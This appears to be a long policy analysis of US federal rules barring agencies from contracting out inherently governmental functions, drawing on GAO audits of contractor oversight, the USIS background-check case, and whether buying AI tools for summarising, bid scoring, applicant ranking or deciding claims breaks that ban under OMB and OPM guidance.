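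The Office of Federal Procurement Policy defended this flexibility. It rejected requests from commenters on the draft for lists of critical or non-critical functions, because which functions are critical depends on each agency's mission and can change over time. It described insourcing as a management tool rather than an end in itself, and expected agencies to correct much of their over-reliance on contractors by putting more resources into managing contracts. It accepted that agencies might need more guidance on comparing costs. Daniel Gordon, who headed the office, told Congress that many agencies already followed similar principles informally and had not greatly reduced their use of contractors. Prairie replied that there was little evidence to test this, since Gordon was speaking about intelligence agencies, whose work is largely classified.

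The critics were right that the definition is vague. It is also slightly circular, because an agency cannot say which functions are critical until it knows what it needs to keep control. But their conclusion is less well supported, because an agency only has to keep enough people to control a critical function, not bring it in-house. An official who wanted to insource everything could exploit the vagueness, but so could one who wanted to avoid hiring, by declaring that nothing was critical or that two engineers were enough. Under the Lexington Institute's alternative, the pension agency could not bring any of the work of running its computers in-house, however dependent on the contractor it became, because that work is not inherently governmental.

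The Department of Energy, which Kelman cites as an agency that works mainly through contractors, was slow to use the new category. In July 2015, nearly four years after the letter took effect, the department's personnel office was still working out which of its functions were critical, according to the department's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2015). This is the opposite of the rapid insourcing that the critics had predicted, though one department's slowness proves little about the others.

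### Guidance or regulation

The 2011 letter appears to remain in force, since it has no expiry date and there is no sign that the procurement office has withdrawn it. It covers both defence and civilian agencies. The office mistakenly addressed the original to civilian agencies only, then corrected this in a notice listed in Justia's *Management and Budget Office February 13, 2012* (2012).

The letter is only policy guidance, however, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has never fully incorporated it. The Department of Energy described its 2015 instructions as interim until the FAR changed. The FAR had a list of functions that are close to inherently governmental before 2011 and still has one, but it has not adopted critical functions as a category. Part 37 of the codified FAR, which covers service contracts, still refers agencies to an older policy letter, 93-1, for advice on managing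 contractors.

The current overhaul has not filled the gap. The FAR Council's *Part 7* (2025), the model text on acquisition planning, lists work that may "cross the line" into the inherently governmental category and makes agency heads responsible for effective official control over contracts. It does not require an agency to identify its critical functions or assess whether it could continue them after a default. The Department of Defense has used this text in place of the codified version since February 2026 (*Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*). The Department of Energy replaced the codified chapter on service contracts in December 2025 (*PF 2026-11 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 37*, 2025).

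The oversight duties in the FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would not fill the gap either. The codified FAR already requires agencies to assign enough qualified employees to oversee contractors who support government decisions, and the proposal keeps that duty in new wording. The employees' task would be to stop contractors from encroaching on reserved functions, which is narrower than keeping the agency able to run its own operations. The duty might not apply to the firm that runs the pension agency's computers, because that firm might never be involved in a reserved decision.

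The proposal keeps a contract clause on continuity for services that are vital to the government and must not stop. Agencies use the clause when they expect a difficult handover, and it commits the outgoing contractor to help train its successor. The clause is useful when a contract ends in an orderly way, but a bankrupt contractor may have nobody left to do the training. The agency would then have to rely on what its own employees know.

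## How well the American limits have held

American agencies mostly judge for themselves whether they have enough capable staff to control their contractors. The main outside check is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its auditors read contract files and interview the officials in charge, usually for a small number of contracts, often chosen because the work is costly or sensitive. Their findings therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does across the government.

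### Planning for oversight

The Department of Homeland Security spends more than three-quarters of its contract money on services. In 2007 its programme officials generally acknowledged that their support contracts came close to inherently governmental work. But according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security*, none of the officials interviewed knew that federal rules required them to assess the risk that contractors would influence government decisions. The department responded by having senior procurement officials review all such contracts worth more than $1 million.

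Thirteen years later, the auditors asked officials in the same department what extra oversight they gave to contracts for sensitive work. GAO's *DHS Service Contracts* (2020) reports that in most cases they described checking the quality of what the contractor delivered. Such checks could not show whether officials were still making the decisions themselves. On a contract to support the development of nuclear detection technology, officials tracked finished tasks and remaining funds, but named no precaution against the contractor's possible access to confidential business information. Officials in one part of the department had previously relied on the contractor to tell them if it was doing work outside the contract.

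Until March 2019 the department used a tool that helped officials calculate how many federal employees they needed to oversee a contract. Of 75 such analyses that GAO looked for, 25 were missing or lacked the calculation. The department then replaced the tool with a shorter form. Nine of the completed forms that GAO examined covered closely associated work, and none stated how many overseers the contract would need. Headquarters officials argued that staff now knew how to plan oversight without a formal process.

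Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is part of the department, disagreed and created its own template for service contracts above $1 million. The template produces a recommended percentage of federal staff, and officials reconsider the staffing whenever they extend a contract or add money to it. This is close to the review that the dam agency in the earlier example would need when its engineers left.

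The department accepted only two of the audit's six recommendations. It added examples of safeguards to the form and now requires officials to record which ones they will use. It refused to issue guidance on calculating how many overseers are needed, saying that its programme offices already certify that they have enough. GAO still listed that recommendation as open in a later update.

After GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), the Department of Defense introduced a checklist for identifying sensitive work and an electronic record of who monitors each contract and what training they have. But by September 2017 it had given contracting officers no further guidance on assessing the risks of such work or overseeing it more closely, and it had no plans to do so. Officials also have to recognise sensitive work before they can oversee it, and they often failed to do so in the contracts examined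 for GAO's *DOD Inventory of Contracted Services* (2015).

The arrangement of the Federal Acquisition Regulation may be part of the problem. GAO's *Managing Service Contracts* (2011) found that officials at five civilian agencies had almost always checked whether a contract included inherently governmental functions. But the requirement for greater oversight of work closely related to those functions was in a different part of the regulation, and the officials did not connect it with that check.

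From 2012, officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had to sign a form stating that they could give special attention to work closely associated with inherently governmental functions. GAO's *Support Service Contracts* (2019) found that the agency did not require contracting officers to write down how they would do this, and did not check whether they had done it. The agency agreed to fix both problems. It added an oversight plan to the form and created a second form setting out the overseers' duties. GAO accepted this as sufficient, although assigning a duty on a form does not prove that anyone carried it out.

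| Agency and year of audit | Sample | Finding on planned oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, 2007 | 9 cases | No official interviewed knew of the requirement |
| Defense, 2009 | 7 acquisitions and 64 related orders | The files contained no evidence that officials had considered the risks |
| Five civilian agencies, 2011 | 12 contracts and orders, at least 9 involving closely associated work | Few officials considered before the award whether the work was closely associated |
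| Defense, 2015 | 28 contract actions, at least 12 apparently involving closely associated work | Officials identified 1 of the 12 before the award |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, 2019 | 12 of 407 contracts | The agency did not require officers to document their plans |
| Homeland Security, 2020 | 8 contracts | Officials on 6 contracts named no extra oversight |

### Finding breaches and correcting them

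Congress requires the Department of Defense to list its contracted services every year and check them for inherently governmental work. For the 2009 fiscal year, the Army found 1,935 instances and the Air Force 91, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2012). Navy headquarters could not say whether its commands had done the review. The services made these classifications themselves, and the auditors did not test them.

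The auditors followed up 12 of the Army and Air Force cases and found that contractors were still doing the work in eight. Nobody had clear responsibility for acting on the results. The Army had concluded that federal employees must do the work, but its officials also pointed to a freeze on civilian posts, which made it hard to hire them.

The Army's high figure may reflect the thoroughness of its review more than its use of contractors. It reviewed its contracts centrally, while the Air Force left the job to its major commands. In a later round, the Army reported the equivalent of more than 44,000 full-time contractor staff on closely associated work, the Air Force about 1,400, and 13 other parts of the department none. GAO attributed some of this variation to differences in their review methods.

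Evidence from the Navy gives some support to the Lexington Institute's fear that officials would misuse these categories to expand their own offices. Two Navy commands reported bringing jobs in-house because the work was inherently governmental. They later said that it was not and gave other reasons, such as better career opportunities for Navy personnel.

Some civilian agencies did bring work back in-house. Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of Homeland Security, cut the number of contractor staff on one contract from 90 to about 22, mainly by giving acquisition and budget work to its own employees. The Transportation Security Administration took back 12 posts for watch officers, who monitor events that could affect air passengers. In the 12 cases from 2011, GAO noticed that the people who raised concerns during a contract were generally new to the office or had inherited the contract.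 Officials who had worked with a contractor for years may have stopped noticing how much they depended on it.

### The USIS background checks

The best-known failure involved USIS, the background-checking company that Kettl described to Congress. The government could lawfully contract out the work USIS did. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal personnel policy, created the company in 1996 by privatizing its own investigations branch, and then became its customer.

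According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO treats the decision to grant a security clearance as inherently governmental, but the gathering and reporting of information for that decision as commercial. The USIS contract followed that division. The company's investigators checked records and interviewed people who knew the applicant. The company was supposed to review each file before sending it to the personnel office. Officials then read the file and decided whether to grant the clearance.

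In 2014 the Justice Department alleged that USIS had skipped its own review on at least 665,000 files between 2008 and 2012, about 40 percent of the total, while presenting them as complete. The company had a financial reason to finish cases quickly. A former manager, rather than a federal overseer, exposed the practice in a 2011 lawsuit. USIS settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million it claimed the government owed it, so no court ruled on the allegations.

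Officials still made the clearance decisions, which were the most important step. But even an official with long experience of clearances could not tell from the paperwork alone which files USIS had reviewed, and many of the unreviewed files may have been sound. The government needed people who could see how the company did its work, for example by repeating a sample of its interviews or checking how it released files. ONR would call this supervision, which takes time and access as well as expertise.

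In February 2014 the personnel office announced that only federal employees would do the final quality review of each investigation. This returned one step of the work to government and gave officials a better chance of catching a bad file, provided there were enough reviewers to read the files properly.

### Who can enforce the limits

The agency itself is the first enforcer and can end a contract, or decline to extend it, if it finds a breach. The White House budget office can review and change an agency's decision about whether a function is inherently governmental, and the FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would keep that power. The budget office also asks civilian agencies to review their service contracts each year, but it relies on what they report. For the 2010 fiscal year, GAO found that nine of 49 agencies had not submitted the required report on their review. The General Services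 Administration had left about $6.4 billion of contract spending out of its inventory.

A company that wants a contract can protest to GAO that the work belongs to federal employees. Few have much reason to, because a successful protest might mean that nobody gets the contract. The Congressional Research Service notes that GAO's protest decisions do not bind agencies.

GAO applies the same test to protests and to agencies' requests for advice. It asks about the contractor's discretion and value judgments, much as the 1998 definition does, and about how closely officials would supervise the work. GAO let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a contractor to write, run and mark the tests for people who operate reactors, and to recommend who should get a licence. The commission's guidelines were so detailed that the contractor had no room for discretion, and officials still issued the licences.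 When the General Services Administration proposed to contract out seven tasks in auditing transport bills, GAO classed two as inherently governmental and two as commercial, and found the other three unclear.

Such challenges have had mixed results. The research service lists jobs that GAO has reserved for the government, such as hearing officer, and jobs it has left open to contractors, such as security guard. But the list combines protests with advisory opinions, so it does not show how often protesters win.

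Judges have been reluctant to intervene. Some have held that the budget office's main policy on contracting out, Circular A-76, is not legally binding, and others have held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally binds agencies, but courts may still defer to an agency's classification. In *Arrowhead Metals v. United States*, a court accepted that coining money is inherently governmental, then let the US Mint decide whether stamping blank discs counted as coining.

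Congress can decide by statute which work stays in-house. It has declared that instructors at the federal law enforcement training centre do inherently governmental work, and it sometimes refuses to pay for contracting out particular jobs. Presidents can also change what counts as inherently governmental. Bill Clinton declared air traffic services inherently governmental in December 2000, and George W. Bush withdrew the declaration eighteen months later.

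The outcome of a protest or lawsuit usually depends on what the contractor will do and who will make the final decision. If an agency keeps the required decisions for its own officials but employs nobody who understands them, a challenger has little basis for a case. Auditors can expose the lack of expertise, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can only recommend a remedy.

### Reserved work without the staff to do it

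Reserving decisions for federal employees does not give them the knowledge to make those decisions. At a Department of Transportation office that collects airline data, contractors had developed the information technology and had been the only people running it for several years. A senior official became worried that no federal employee knew enough to oversee them. The office planned to turn some of the contractors' jobs into federal posts, but GAO found that tight budgets and competing priorities had delayed the hiring.

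Rules on money and staffing often push agencies towards contractors. The Federal Transit Administration, which helps pay for local public transport, had about $77 million in 2011 to oversee the projects it funded. It could spend this on contractors but not on employees, and contractors had done the work for more than 20 years. Ginnie Mae, a federal body that guarantees mortgage-backed securities, turned to contractors for data analysis because its workload had grown but its authority to hire had not increased for several years.

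Cuts can also change the kind of expertise that remains. At the National Nuclear Security Administration, a legal cap on staff fell to 1,690, and federal posts fell by 9 percent between 2013 and 2018. Spending on support contracts rose to $193 million, nearly 40 percent more than in 2010, which officials attributed to a larger workload and the lower cap. According to GAO, the office that handles acquisitions and projects grew by 7 percent, while the nuclear nonproliferation office and the Los Alamos field office each lost 22 percent of their posts. The field office's specialists oversee the contractor that runs the weapons laboratory. The main weapons office grew slightly. But an agency can gain people who administer contracts while losing people who understand the work, like the dam agency with eleven administrators and one engineer.

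Congress does stop agencies from using competitions under Circular A-76 to convert civil servants' jobs to contract work. Agencies used to hold these competitions to decide whether their own employees or a private firm should do commercial work. Since the 2008 fiscal year, a succession of spending laws has barred agencies from starting new ones. The FAR Council now proposes to delete the unused competition rules from the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

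The hold helps an agency keep its existing staff, but it was not designed to preserve expertise. It covers a mailroom clerk as well as an engineer who checks contractors' calculations, and it does not require the agency to replace the engineer when he or she retires. It also does not prevent an agency from giving new work to a contractor.

About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025. That total does not subtract new recruits or show how many of those who left had overseen contracts. The damage to oversight, if any, is hard to measure because many agencies never recorded how many overseers each contract needed. An agency may still have a signed assurance on file that it can control a contractor, although the people it was counting on have left. At Homeland Security, officials from three of the four offices audited in 2020 had no formal process for updating their plans, even when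 the contract changed.

Fewer overseers may be enough if the government also does less, but a similar assumption proved wrong at one of British Energy's subsidiaries in the 1990s. The nuclear weapons agency's experience suggests that it could also prove wrong in the US federal government, but that is only one agency, and its workload was growing.

### Paperwork or deterrent?

A sceptic could conclude from this record that the American limits are mostly paperwork. Officials certify that they have enough staff without working out how many they need, and agencies decide for themselves how to classify borderline contracts. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, gave Accenture a $297 million contract to help it hire staff, and classified the work as "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. POGO, a watchdog group, objected that interviewing and selection are reserved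 for government employees, and that the contract rewarded the number of recruits over their quality. Whether the contract broke the rule depends on what Accenture's staff did from day to day, however the agency classified the work.

Evidence also suggests that the ban deters the clearest breaches. When 40 civilian agencies reported on their contracts for the 2010 fiscal year, they identified only three in which contractors might have been doing inherently governmental work, compared with 104 instances of closely associated work. Most of the officials interviewed for the 2011 audit had checked for reserved functions before awarding a contract. If the ban leads an official not to propose a contract, auditors have no file to examine, so they may underestimate its effect.

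Three contracts is still surprisingly few, given that the Army alone found 1,935 instances when it looked carefully. The civilian agencies may have had fewer breaches or searched less thoroughly. The case for deterrence is strongest for formal acts such as awarding a contract or granting a clearance, because it is fairly easy to tell who signed. It is much weaker for the duty to oversee contractors closely. The procurement office had spelled out that duty in 2011, yet more than eight years later officials on six of the eight Homeland Security contracts could not name anything extra they had done to meet it.

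## Whether buying an AI system breaks the American ban

A federal agency may not hire a consultancy to decide who gets a licence, so it may seem obvious that it may not buy software to decide either. But the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions stops such a purchase only if four premises hold:

1. The purchase is a contract for services.
2. The AI vendor performs the function, rather than the official who uses the system.
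3. The function involves discretion that the law reserves to federal employees.
4. Someone other than the buying agency will check.

Outside checks do not affect whether a purchase is legal, but an agency that breaks the ban unnoticed has little reason to stop. The argument that a purchase breaks the ban is strong when a company uses its own AI to run a decision process for an agency. It is much weaker when officials operate the software themselves, even if the software influences the decision just as much.

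### Services, products and updates

The FAR Council's model text, published on its *FAR Overhaul* website, applies the ban to "all contracts for services". An agency can buy much the same AI in several ways, and only some are clearly services. Suppose a permit office wants a system that drafts decisions. If it hires a company to process applications with the company's own AI, it has clearly bought a service. If it licenses a program and runs it on its own computers, it has probably bought a product. Access to a hosted model is harder to classify. The vendor runs the computers and may call this a service, but the FAR defines a service contract by the contractor's time and effort, and none of the vendor's staff spend time on the office's permits.

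Calling a system "commercial" does not exempt it, because services can be commercial too. But the rules do push agencies towards standard goods. The model text tells them to buy commercial products or services whenever feasible. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* says the rules proposed in June 2026 would also require contracting officers to look first at commercial offerings on existing government-wide contracts, then at other commercial offerings, and only then at custom work.

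An agency can also get AI without buying anything new. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, covers AI contracts in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22. The memo exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To qualify, a product must be widely available to the public and have substantial uses other than AI. A word processor that suggests text would normally be exempt, but one bought mainly for its AI would not.

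A specialised records system for government offices would probably fall outside the exemption. But its maker may later add a button that summarises case files without a new statement of work, and so without a new written determination. The agency might learn of the button from its own staff unless its contract requires the vendor to give notice before adding AI features, a requirement OMB tells agencies to consider.

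M-25-22 also leaves out AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its work, but this gap matters less for the ban. A consultancy barred from choosing grant recipients is also barred from choosing them with a chatbot, because the contract is for services whichever tools the consultancy uses. Agencies have difficulty finding out whether a contractor uses AI, so OMB asks them to decide when bidders should disclose it.

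The ban arguably applies to products too. The model text makes agency heads responsible for ensuring that no purchase request or contract results in a contractor performing a reserved function, and that sentence is not limited to services. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would likewise forbid "a contract" for such a function. An agency that bought a system to decide benefit claims would therefore be unwise to rely on the defence that the system is a product. Whether the ban covers an ordinary software licence is uncertain.

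### Who performs the function

The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids using contracts "for the performance of inherently governmental functions", but does not specify who must be performing them. The stated purpose of the rules in the model text is to keep contractors from performing these functions, which suggests that the vendor itself must be doing the work. A literal reading would also cover an agency that made reserved decisions with any purchased tool, though nobody thinks that a software company has set the government's budget because officials worked it out in the company's spreadsheet.

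An agency can therefore reply that its AI is a tool and that its own official makes the decision. This is a good reply when the official sets the question, examines the answer and could have reached a different one, but a poor one when an AI agent issues decisions while no official is watching, because the official has not performed the function. Even then, the vendor has not necessarily performed it, since the vendor may not know that the case exists.

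The 1998 definition describes inherently governmental functions as ones that federal employees must perform. A decision that an AI system makes instead of an employee is hard to reconcile with that definition, whether the agency bought the system or built it. The ban in the FAR is narrower because it regulates contracts, so it would not apply to an agency whose own programmers wrote an agent to decide claims.

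The AI tool SweetREX shows how hard it can be to separate the vendor's role from the government's. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, of the Center for Progressive Reform, describe it in *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment. An economics undergraduate created the tool, which runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk, used it to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. Housing department staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations.

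Only federal employees may decide the content of regulations, and presuming that the tool is right takes some of that decision away from them. But it would be strange to say that Google set housing policy, because it supplied a general model, and people working for the government chose the task and told staff to defer to the results. If anyone improperly gave up a reserved decision, it was the government, and the ban on contracting out is poorly suited to preventing that.

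### Policy choices in a system's design

A better argument that vendors perform government functions concerns what they do before an agency switches the system on. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that designing a machine-learning system involves choices about goals, values and acceptable errors. If the agency does not make those choices, the vendor does. For instance, setting a fraud detector to catch more fraud can also make it flag more innocent people, so someone has to decide how many false accusations are tolerable.

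Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in the food stamp programme. In 2002 the department disqualified several grocery shops that served mainly Muslim East African customers. The algorithm had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. A newspaper reporter found innocent explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought a lot at once, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than the pound. The system's designers had assumed that honest shoppers everywhere behave alike. Mulligan and Bamberger consider it a policy decision whether to use one model for all shoppers or separate models for different groups.

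Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Wisconsin courts used it in sentencing, and a defendant named Eric Loomis challenged it, partly over its treatment of gender. The state's highest court decided the case without anyone establishing exactly how the program used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever considered the question, and concluded that it had left the choice to the vendor. Programs of this kind also tend to predict new arrests, because nobody has a record of every new crime. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, predicting arrests instead of crimes makes people who live there look more dangerous.

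Wisconsin is not subject to the federal ban, but the reasoning applies to federal agencies. A vendor that decides what counts as suspicious has made a general judgment that will affect thousands of cases. Under the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's 2011 letter, a contractor may exercise discretion if the agency has set a range of acceptable decisions and oversees the contractor's choices. An agency could meet that standard if it chose the error rate itself or knowingly approved the vendor's choice, but not if it didn't know there was a choice.

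Evidence from states and cities suggests that such ignorance is common. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sought records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most had no record of the problem the program was meant to solve or how they would measure success.

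This argument is somewhat weaker for the general-purpose language models that agencies buy today. The maker of a fraud detector has to decide what fraud looks like, but the maker of a general model can leave much of that to the agency's instructions. An official could tell the model that payments in whole dollars are normal in some shops. But the official would have to know this mattered, and the vendor's training would still affect how the model applied a vague criterion such as "strong leadership potential".

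Mulligan and Bamberger blame a "procurement mindset", in which agencies buy AI systems like any other equipment and follow rules about price and fair competition. Instead of a wider ban, they want agencies to treat important design choices as policymaking, which would mean consulting experts, giving reasons and letting the public take part. Federal law generally exempts contracts from the public consultation it requires for new regulations, so a vendor's design can avoid the scrutiny that the same policy would receive if an agency published it as a rule.

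Cary Coglianese and David Lehr foresee algorithms deciding some cases, and even making some rules, without human involvement. Mulligan and Bamberger cite this work as a sign of how much policy such systems could settle. Coglianese and Lehr emphasise how accurate the systems can be. Accuracy matters, since a slow and inconsistent human process also harms people, but it can only be measured against a target that someone still has to choose.

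### Summaries and bid scores

A document summariser is the easiest system to defend, because the 1998 definition normally excludes gathering information for officials, and a contractor's employee could lawfully summarise a file by hand. The danger is that the summary omits something the official needs. Suppose a farmer misses a grant deadline because of a flood and encloses a letter to prove it. If the summary leaves out the letter, the official may reject the application without knowing there was a question of good cause to decide. The official has then not properly exercised the reserved discretion, even though the vendor has not exercised it in any ordinary sense.

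Scoring bids is closer to a decision reserved for officials. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) lists tasks that AI could speed up, such as finding gaps in a proposal, comparing it with the agency's requirements and summarising its technical approach. But it warns that choosing a supplier involves more than processing documents. Since contractors are allowed to help evaluate proposals, a scoring tool is probably lawful if officials use its scores as advice.

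An AI tool may face fewer restrictions than a human adviser. The limit on hiring outside advisers to evaluate bids applies to "advisory and assistance services", and an agency could argue that a software licence is not such a service. If that argument held, the agency could use the tool to evaluate bids without first looking for a federal employee to do it.

Some agencies now promise bidders that people will make the decisions. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a solicitation in which US Special Operations Command said it might use AI to summarise proposals, check compliance and highlight "potential strength, weakness, or risk". The command promised that its own personnel would make all final judgments and that it would "not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool".

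The promise reserves the final decision for officials but leaves a great deal to the tool. The law firm points out that when an agency weighs quality against price, it bases the award almost entirely on strengths, weaknesses and risks. If the tool misses a bidder's main strength, officials may compare the bids honestly and still choose the wrong one. The command also said the system would not save its reports. Without them, a losing bidder would struggle to show that the tool had made a mistake or that officials had copied its conclusions.

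### Ranking job applicants

The FAR allows only federal employees to handle "selection or non-selection" for federal jobs, including interviews. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued on 27 August 2026, encourages agencies to use AI throughout the hiring process. OPM hopes AI will help cut the average time to hire to 80 days.

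OPM takes its main test from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House memo on using AI, numbered M-25-21. OMB calls AI "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety, or access to things like jobs and public services. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including screening job applicants and deciding benefit claims, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

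Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small, temporary pilots are exempt.

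OPM's test depends on what actually justifies the decision. The AI's output generally is not a principal basis if an official reads the application, evaluates it independently and reaches the same conclusion, but it is a principal basis if officials merely ratify it, whatever the formal procedure. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy gives a similar warning about rubber stamps, but OPM explains more precisely what evidence an agency needs. The official's reasons must refer to the application itself, not just repeat the AI's reasons.

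The consequences are very different, however. The table compares the FAR's limits on contractors with OPM's advice on AI.

| Task | A contractor's staff | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a position description | May draft it for an official to approve | May draft it for an official to review and adopt |
| Screening résumés | May apply the agency's guidelines | May compare them with the agency's criteria; high-impact unless an official independently reviews the record |
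| Scoring and ranking | May break the ban if the criteria require judgment | May score; high-impact if officials cannot trace and confirm the scores |
| Selecting or rejecting | Reserved to federal employees | May recommend; high-impact if the recommendation supplies the justification |

OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption". An agency would break the ban if a consultancy's ranking effectively decided who got a job. But if the ranking came from an AI system, the agency would have to test and monitor the system and offer appeals, or obtain a waiver, for which OPM supplies model wording.

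The two sets of rules do not formally conflict. OMB's memos leave other federal policies in force, so an agency that buys a ranking system must still obey the ban wherever it applies. But none of the three memos, two from OMB and one from OPM, mentions inherently governmental functions, so a personnel office could follow them all carefully without asking whether it was contracting out a reserved decision.

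OPM's conditions could also use up much of the time that AI is meant to save. In the earlier example, 400 people applied for a post and a contractor passed on 12. An official who spent 15 minutes on each of the 400 applications would need 100 hours. Spending three minutes on an AI summary of each would take only 20 hours, but OPM expects the official to consider the whole file. OPM also tells agencies to check accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to rejections. Sampling is sensible for a clear requirement such as an engineering degree, but it is a weak safeguard for "strong leadership potential", because the official may have no settled answer to check the sample against.

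OPM also plans to add AI features to the hiring software it provides to other agencies. An agency using that software would get the ranking from another part of the government, and any contract with an AI company would probably be OPM's. That would make it even harder to argue that the hiring agency had contracted out its decision.

### Agents that issue decisions

An agent that approves or refuses applications comes closest to breaking the ban, because it can commit the government to one outcome when others are available. Its discretion depends on the rules it applies. It has almost none if it gives campsite permits to the first 50 people who ask, but a lot if it decides whether a disabled applicant can reasonably be expected to work. No price range or simple formula would constrain the decision about work as the Office of Federal Procurement Policy requires.

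If a housing agency hires a company to decide claims for rent support, and the company uses its own AI agent to decide them, the purchase breaks the ban, just as it would if the company used clerks. The contract is for services, the company performs the work, and the decisions require judgment about entitlements. If the agency instead licenses the same AI agent and runs it on the agency's own computers, claimants would get the same decisions, but the agency could argue that it had bought a product and was deciding the claims itself.

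That argument has some merit, because in the second arrangement the agency can change the agent's instructions, inspect its records and switch it off. Officials would keep real control if they wrote detailed criteria and reviewed enough cases. But if they installed the agent and went back to other work, the two arrangements would differ mainly in who owned the computers.

In M-25-21, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it decides claims for benefits such as public housing. The memo's rules cover systems that agencies build as well as those they buy, while the ban may not cover both. But OMB does not require a person to make each decision. It requires oversight "suitable" to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. A housing agency could in principle let an AI agent decide every claim and still comply, provided the agency tested and monitored the agent and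 let claimants appeal to a person.

### What a vendor has to reveal

To certify that a vendor is not making reserved choices, an agency must know which choices the vendor has made. Goodwin and Salem argue that the rules for buying commercial products make this hard to find out. Part 12 of the FAR, which stems from a 1994 law, lets agencies buy commercial goods quickly on roughly the same terms as other customers. An agency may ask for more, such as information about training data, but the vendor can refuse. Goodwin and Salem say that most federal AI purchases go through Part 12.

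Goodwin and Salem are mainly concerned with regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down a rule if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. They reason that a model may have absorbed such factors from its training data without the agency's knowledge, for instance from racist or sexist material on internet forums. They conclude that an agency generally cannot comply with the Act if it makes rules using a model bought under Part 12.

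That conclusion seems too strong. Human officials have also absorbed prejudices, and courts usually examine an agency's process and reasons rather than what its staff were thinking. If a model drafts a rule and officials then support it with their own evidence and analysis, a court could review that work without seeing the training data. The argument is stronger for a tool like SweetREX, where staff had to justify disagreeing with the model but could presumably agree without giving a reason.

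OMB has already told agencies to demand more than an ordinary customer might get. Under M-25-22, AI contracts must let the agency regularly monitor a system's performance and risks. When the agency tests the system independently, it must use data it has defined itself, and the vendor must give it enough access and time to finish. OMB adds that the vendor should not have access to those data. Contracts must also make it easier to change vendors and permanently prohibit using the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without its consent. These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025 and to older contracts renewed since then.

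Goodwin and Salem reply that M-25-22 binds agencies, not vendors, so its terms have no effect until a vendor accepts them in a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would bind vendors directly. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the clause would let the government test systems for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, without revealing how, and would override a vendor's conflicting commercial terms. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* adds that the clause would cover AI that contractors use in their work as well as AI they supply. Technology companies objected that the clause was vague and threatened their intellectual property.

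Goodwin and Salem think this clause, like OMB's memos, attaches special demands to a process not designed for them. They would instead have agencies negotiate terms with bidders under Part 15 of the FAR. Negotiation would be slower, and they accept that it would be wasteful for routine purchases. It would also not guarantee disclosure, since a vendor with many other customers could decline to bid.

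Testing may be more useful than disclosure for many purposes. The Department of Agriculture could have run its fraud detector on records from honest East African shops and seen the false alarms without reading any code. OMB tells agencies that have no access to a model to query the system and study the answers. But staff have to know which cases to try, and a test would not have exposed the error if nobody had thought of those shops.

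The White House has also asked for contract terms on bias. The Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) gave its contracting officers instructions on M-26-04, a December 2025 memo about "unbiased AI principles". Rules against bias affect what a system may tell an official, but they do not determine how much of the decision the official must make.

### Who would check

A company that loses a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office. Burr & Forman report that Salient CRGT did so in a recent case, claiming that an agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The company later dropped the argument, apparently because it lacked the information to support it. If an agency's AI tool deletes its reports, as Special Operations Command said its system would, later protesters will have the same problem.

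Even a successful protest of this kind would not settle whether an agency could lawfully buy the AI, because it would concern only how the agency used AI to choose a supplier. A rival seller has little reason to question whether buying the AI was lawful. Mulligan and Bamberger note that procurement law mostly reserves challenges for disappointed competitors, so the people whose benefits or jobs depend on a system usually cannot contest its purchase. Those people may be able to appeal the decision in their own case, but an appeal could correct an error without revealing who set the policy behind it.

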